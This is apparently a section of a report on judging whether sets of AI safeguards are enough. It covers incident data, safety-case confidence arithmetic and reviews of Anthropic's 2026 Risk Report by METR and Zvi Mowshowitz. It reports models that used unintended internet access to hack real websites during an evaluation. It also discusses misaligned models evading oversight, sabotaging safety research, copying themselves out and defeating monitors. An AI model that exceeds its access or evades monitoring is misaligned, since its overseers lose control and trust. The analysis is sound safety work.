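Testing every policy and combination separately was impossible, so the researchers worked backwards. They first searched for sudden, lasting drops in a country's emissions from buildings, electricity, industry or transport. They compared each country with a control group and allowed for economic output, population, weather and existing trends. They then checked which policies had started or become stricter within about two years of each drop.

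They found 69 large drops, averaging 19 per cent, and could match 63 of them to at least one policy. About 70 per cent of the matched drops coincided with two or more policies. Bans and phase-outs in the buildings sector, such as those on fossil-fuel heating, coincided with an average drop of about 32 per cent when combined with other policies, but only 13 per cent alone. Taxes and other charges on energy or carbon were the main exception, doing about as well alone as in a mix, or better.

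The British electricity sector shows why such results are hard to attribute to individual policies. Earlier studies had credited most of its fall in emissions to a minimum carbon price introduced in 2013. The new data showed that the same mix included at least six other measures, among them subsidies for renewable energy and an announcement that coal plants would close. Stechemesser and colleagues could not tell whether one policy in a mix caused most of the reduction or whether another policy weakened its effect.

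Their comparison is also limited because it covers only successes. Suppose 100 countries adopt a mix that works in just one of them, where it cuts emissions by 30 per cent, while ten countries adopt a tax that cuts emissions by 20 per cent in all ten. The mix looks better among the successes, but a government should choose the tax. The method also could not detect drops smaller than 4.5 to 13 per cent. The OECD's *What works groundbreaking evaluation on the effectiveness of climate policies* (2025) states without qualification that mixes reduce emissions more than single policies. Stechemesser and colleagues more carefully call the comparison "suggestive evidence" and warn against treating their estimates as the average effect of a policy.

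### What AI policy would need for a similar study

AI policy lacks most of the conditions that made this study possible. Emissions have a common unit and decades of yearly records, while AI harms have neither. The climate researchers also had an international database showing when each country adopted or tightened its policies. The 831 mitigations that the MIT AI Risk Initiative collected are descriptions from documents and do not show who adopted which measure or when.

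A control group is also harder to find. A carbon tax mainly affects the country that introduces it, but an AI company usually sells the same model in many countries. If a California law leads a company to improve its filter everywhere, comparing California with Texas will make the law look ineffective. Comparing companies may work better, if the evaluator accounts for users who switch between them.

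This method will still not work for rare disasters. If a measure cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2 to 1 per cent, decades may pass without one whether or not the measure is in place. The effect of a package of mitigations on frequent harms such as fraud is much more likely to be measurable, if incident records contain enough detail.

| What to record | What it would allow |
|---|---|
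| Date and place | Comparing harm before and after a policy, and between places |
| AI system and version | Detecting moves to less protected models |
| What the AI contributed | Separating its effect from harm that people would have caused anyway |
| Measures in force, and which ones failed | Counting joint failures |
| Damage in fixed units | Comparing the severity of incidents |
| Near misses | Learning from failures that did no harm |
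| Amount of use | Turning counts of incidents into rates |

Existing records fall well short of this. Jackson and colleagues report that these records often omit the AI tools or abilities involved in an incident. Software vulnerability databases typically don't record AI's part in an attack, even when other sources confirm it. Estimates of damage vary widely, and developers tend to publicise successes more than failures.

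New reporting rules will supply more data but also distort comparisons over time. Suppose there are 1,000 incidents a year and companies report 10 per cent of them. A new law raises the reporting rate to 50 per cent, and the number of incidents falls to 800. Reports rise from 100 to 400, so incidents appear to have quadrupled when they have fallen by a fifth. Evaluators can guard against this by tracking a source the law does not affect, such as insurance claims, or by investigating a random sample of cases to estimate how many go unreported.

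Incident records also do not show when a measure is slowly weakening but has not yet failed. To detect this, Carlucci and colleagues recommend regularly reporting figures such as staff response times to alerts, each reviewer's workload and the number of exceptions to the rules in force. Since some of these details would help attackers, they suggest that companies publish only summaries and give the full data to an auditor in confidence.

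## Judging whether the measures together are enough

Whoever decides on a release usually receives a safety case along with the test results. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a main claim, such as "with its safeguards, this coding agent adds less than $20 million a year to the expected damage from cybercrime", and breaks it down into smaller claims that people can check.

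### What the case must show about a set

Clymer and colleagues outline such a case at the end of their risk model for misuse safeguards. The table compares their outline with what a decision-maker needs to know about any set of measures.

| The case must show | In the outline | A reason to reject the case |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the paths to harm | The AI can cause this kind of harm only by helping novices along one path that experts have studied | Skilled groups could use it too |
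| Evidence on the whole set | Tests understate how well the safeguards work, if they err at all | The tested safeguards are stronger than those in use |
| Named dependencies | No separate claim, though the red team faces most safeguards together | Several claims rest on one untested assumption |
| A plan for failure | The developer brings the risk back down within a month of noticing a rise | The risk could pass the limit sooner |

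A developer's plan for responding when safeguards fail affects how much risk is acceptable today. Suppose the limit is $20 million a year and the current estimate is $12 million. If a trick that defeats the safeguards began to spread, the estimate would rise by $3 million a week. A developer that needs four weeks to respond would reach $24 million, so it should reject the case even though today's risk is well below the limit. With a two-week response, the estimate would peak at $18 million. Clymer and colleagues therefore require the forecast for a month ahead to stay below the limit, even if the safeguards suddenly stop working.

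Their outline also includes the claim that the safeguards will stay in place, which is easy to take for granted. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for these chats for eleven months. Contractors are probably much less likely than the public to want a weapon, so the number of chats overstates the danger. But a filter's test results don't apply to traffic that never reaches it. If 3 per cent of dangerous requests bypass a filter, and it misses 1 per cent of the rest, almost 4 per cent get through.

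### When every claim has to hold

If the main claim depends on ten smaller claims all being true, and each has an independent 95 per cent chance, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. The outline by Clymer and colleagues has eleven claims that it does not break down further. At 95 per cent each, the chance that all eleven are true is about 57 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure of all eleven, the decision-maker would need to be about 99.5 per cent sure of each.

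A case can instead include several arguments, any one of which would be enough. For example, a developer might argue that its model is too weak to help with a serious cyberattack, and that the safeguards would stop anyone who tried to use it for one. If each of the two arguments has an independent 80 per cent chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound is 96 per cent.

Shared sources of doubt have opposite effects on these two structures:

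| Structure | Doubts independent | All doubts from one source | Doubts never coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten claims at 95%, all needed | 60% | 95% | 50% |
| Two arguments at 80%, one needed | 96% | 80% | 100% |

Overlapping doubts help when every claim has to hold, because fewer situations then break the argument, but they reduce the benefit of a second argument when either one would be enough. The two cyber arguments could both depend on the same capability evaluation, since the developer designs its safeguard tests around what that evaluation found. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the evaluation is badly wrong and both arguments fail, and that otherwise each has an independent 89 per cent chance of being sound. Each is still about 80 per cent likely to be sound overall, but the chance that at least one is sound is 89 per cent, compared with 96 per cent if the two were fully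 independent.

A 60 per cent chance that every claim is true does not mean a 40 per cent chance of disaster. The system may be safe even if one of the claims is false, especially if the developer has chosen cautious figures elsewhere. But doubt about the argument does limit how low a risk anyone can honestly report. Suppose a case puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.1 per cent, and the decision-maker is 95 per cent confident in the reasoning. If the reasoning is wrong, the chance might be 5 per cent. The overall estimate is then:

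0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 5% = 0.345%

More than two-thirds of the total comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Adding another safeguard to the calculation would hardly change the total, but checking the argument might.

### How Assurance 2.0 handles doubt

The computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby described Assurance 2.0, a method for building and challenging safety cases. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies it to an argument that an AI system, even without safeguards, lacks the ability to make cyberattacks worse.

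They took a small fragment of the argument, with seven components, and calculated the confidence it would support in two ways. One multiplies the confidence in each component. The other adds up the doubts and subtracts them from 100 per cent, which gives a lower limit that holds even if the doubts are not independent. By either method, 95 per cent confidence in the fragment required 99.3 per cent confidence in each component:

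- Product: 0.993⁷ = 95.2 per cent
- Sum of doubts: 100 − 7 × 0.7 = 95.1 per cent

Barrett and colleagues thought such confidence would be very hard to reach, particularly for claims about future events, and even harder for a complete case. They noted that several different arguments for the same claim might provide more confidence. A developer could also make the main claim less ambitious. It can probably be more confident that the chance of $1 billion in damage is below 1 per cent than that there is no cyber risk.

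In this method, a "defeater" is a specific reason to doubt a claim, such as the possibility that testers failed to bring out everything the model can do. Because developers have blind spots about their own systems, Barrett and colleagues recommend that outsiders help look for defeaters, with the explicit goal of finding flaws. The developer then tries to remove each doubt by adding evidence or by changing the system or the argument. Any doubt that remains is a residual risk, and someone has to judge whether it is tolerable. Recording each remaining doubt separately is more useful to a decision-maker than averaging them into a single confidence figure.

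Developers cannot investigate every doubt at once, so Barrett and colleagues rank doubts by how likely each is to be justified, how much it would lower confidence or damage the argument's logic, and how much work it would take to resolve. Suppose one doubt has a 30 per cent chance of being justified, would lower confidence by 10 percentage points and takes two weeks to investigate. Another has a 10 per cent chance, would lower confidence by 40 points and takes eight weeks. The expected losses are 3 and 4 points, or 1.5 and 0.5 points per week of investigation. The developer should normally start with the first doubt, unless the second would make the whole argument invalid.

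Barrett and colleagues found it difficult to put credible numbers on confidence, but thought that trying to do so improved the case. These figures seem more useful for finding where an argument is weak than for judging whether it is strong enough.

### What current rules require

Standards for aircraft software and car electronics specify how much assurance each level of risk requires. Barrett and colleagues point out that developers of advanced AI have no such standard and must decide for themselves how much assurance is enough. Recent laws have only partly filled the gap.

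The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to having companies evaluate a set of measures as a whole. The code is voluntary and helps companies comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to model and estimate the systemic risks of their most advanced models, and to go ahead only if they judge each risk and the overall risk acceptable. Their judgement must include a safety margin for uncertainty about the model's abilities, the risk assessment, and the mitigations, which people might get around or switch off.

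The Code does not set the size of the margin or specify how to combine the measures. Jackson and colleagues note that it calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining the term, and that experts don't agree on what the state of the art is. This leaves room for serious errors. Suppose a company accepts a residual risk of up to 2 per cent, estimates 1 per cent by multiplying failure rates, and treats the difference as its margin. The chatbot's filter and monitoring let through twice as many users as multiplication predicted. An error of that size would raise the company's risk to 2 per cent, leaving no margin for anything else.

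California's SB 53 is less demanding. It requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks, apply mitigations, and review whether those mitigations are adequate before deciding to release a model. In practice, the framework is a list of measures and procedures, so a developer could describe its audits, filters and monitoring, and how managers approve them, without estimating what they achieve together. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on published frameworks. Neither law sets a limit on residual risk or requires developers to test their safeguards in combination.

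These duties still have some value, because outsiders can compare a published framework with what the company does. But Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies rarely make standard safety claims that an auditor could prove true or false, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. A regulator could help without a new law by asking each company which failures it assumed to be independent.

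### Anthropic's argument and METR's review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, which roughly means reasoning that an informed person would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. It considered eight pathways to catastrophe, such as models sabotaging safety research or copying themselves to outside computers.

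Anthropic divided the risk from these pathways into three parts. One comes from misalignment it already knows about. Another comes from unknown misalignment that appears in many situations ("pervasive"), and the last from unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones ("context-dependent"). It broke each part down in the same way:

risk = chance that the misalignment occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents

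Safeguards such as monitoring mainly affect the last factor. Anthropic supported its ratings with eight main claims, which used terms such as "low", "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated". It made separate claims about deliberately engineered misalignment and about whether the eight pathways were enough.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz examined Anthropic's argument claim by claim and found that it depends most on the first claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities" (the ability to evade oversight undetected). Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false, so the claims provide much less independent support than their number suggests.

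This dependency also affects the multiplication. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a model has undetected pervasive misalignment, and that safeguards normally prevent 80 per cent of the harm. Multiplying 5 per cent by the remaining 20 per cent gives 1 per cent. But a model whose misalignment escaped every test is probably good at hiding it. If safeguards would prevent only 20 per cent of the harm from such a model, the result is 4 per cent. Mowshowitz rejects Anthropic's claim about mitigating this kind of misalignment for essentially this reason. Anthropic had partly allowed for the problem, since it called mitigation only "somewhat likely" here.

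Another part of the argument is that a model would probably need many harmful attempts to cause a catastrophe, that many of these would happen where Anthropic monitors, and that Anthropic would detect at least one and respond. If monitoring had an independent 5 per cent chance of catching each attempt, it would catch at least one of 100 attempts more than 99 per cent of the time. But if there is a 20 per cent chance that monitoring cannot detect that kind of behaviour at all, the figure falls to about 80 per cent, and more attempts would barely raise it. Mowshowitz points to an evaluation in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found this only in a later review, prompted by events at OpenAI.

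He also doubts that the eight pathways are a fair test of coverage. Anthropic chose them and then explained how it had dealt with each, so its success with them is little evidence about a pathway it did not think of. He says that the claims together implied a "very low" risk, but that Anthropic reported "low" because of its uncertainty. He agrees with that adjustment, which works like a safety margin.

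METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published its assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

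The reason for a low risk matters as much as the rating. Consider two companies with invented figures:

| | Misalignment occurs | Chance of catastrophe if it does | Share not prevented | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 20% | 0.1% | 50% | 0.01% |
| Company B | 2% | 5% | 10% | 0.01% |

Company A is safe because its model can do little damage. Without safeguards, its risk would be 0.02 per cent, and together they reduce it by only 0.01 percentage points. If its next model is as capable as company B's and nothing else changes, its risk will rise fiftyfold, to 0.5 per cent. METR's assessment suggests that Anthropic was more like company A, so the low rating is weak evidence about its safeguards and could quickly go out of date.

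Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted parts of the review, but made no redactions.

Other METR reviews separate the conclusion from the argument for it. In March, METR (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", although several of Anthropic's supporting claims were weak. METR was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, accepted that catastrophic risk was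 low in July but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A decision-maker should record separate verdicts on the conclusion and the argument, because a conclusion that is right for reasons outside the safety case may not hold for the next model.

Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly to the October review, but it has responded to a separate METR study of how much AI speeds up its research. In a letter to a British parliamentary committee on 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, wrote that the company broadly agreed with that study. She accepted that its redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Later reviews of misalignment may rest on better evidence, since Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access".

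### Choosing what to add or drop

If the case fails, or protection costs too much, the company has to change the set of measures. A measure is worth adding if the harm it would prevent, given everything already in place, outweighs the cost of running it and the harm from its false alarms.

Suppose the existing filter misses 10 per cent of attacks. The company could add a similar filter that also misses 10 per cent, with a correlation of ρ between their failures. From the formula for joint failure rates, the second filter misses this share of the attacks that get past the first:

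0.1 + 0.9ρ

A different measure that fails independently is the better choice if its own miss rate is below that figure.

| Correlation between the two filters | The different measure wins if it misses less than |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 55% |
| 0.8 | 82% |

At a correlation of 0.5, a measure that misses half of all attacks is better than a second filter that misses only a tenth.

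Costs and false alarms can change the choice. Suppose 50 attacks a year get past the coding agent's present safeguards, and each causes $100,000 of damage on average. The company considers a second filter and a check on suspicious payments. It estimates these yearly figures:

| | Second filter | Payment check | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further attacks stopped | 20 | 25 | 33 |
| Damage prevented | $2.0m | $2.5m | $3.3m |
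| Running cost | $0.6m | $0.9m | $1.5m |
| Cost of false alarms | $0.4m | $0.1m | $0.5m |
| Net benefit | $1.0m | **$1.5m** | $1.3m |

Either measure is worth having by itself, but the company should add only the payment check. Once that is in place, the filter would prevent another $0.8 million of damage at a cost of $1 million. But if a regulator allows no more than 20 successful attacks a year, the company needs both measures, because the payment check alone leaves 25 and the two together leave 17. When there is a limit on risk, the company should first identify which sets of measures meet it, then compare their costs to find the cheapest.

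The company can use the same calculation in reverse to decide whether to drop a measure, but it should drop only one at a time and then retest, in case two measures duplicate each other. It should also allow for times when another safeguard isn't working. Suppose monitoring stops only 10 attacks a year while the filter works, but would stop them at a rate of 400 a year if the filter were off. If the filter is off 5 per cent of the time, monitoring stops 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 400 = 29.5 attacks a year, almost three times the number expected from a test with the filter working.

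### A checklist for reporting a combined estimate

1. State the harm, the period, the baseline and the acceptable limit.
2. List the measures with their versions and settings, and the share of use for which each was actually in force.
3. Give the residual risk as a range, and the combined effect in absolute terms.
4. Explain whether the estimate comes from a test of the whole set, a model or expert judgement, and which failures it treats as independent.
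5. Name the assumptions and systems that several measures share, and show how the estimate changes if each one fails.
6. Separate the risk reduction due to the measures from the risk that is low because the AI has limited capabilities.
7. Report each measure's marginal contribution, cost and false alarms.
8. List the known hazards that have no number.
9. Specify what would make the estimate invalid, who would respond and how quickly.
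10. Name the outside reviewers, what they were able to see, and whether the company could change or block their findings.
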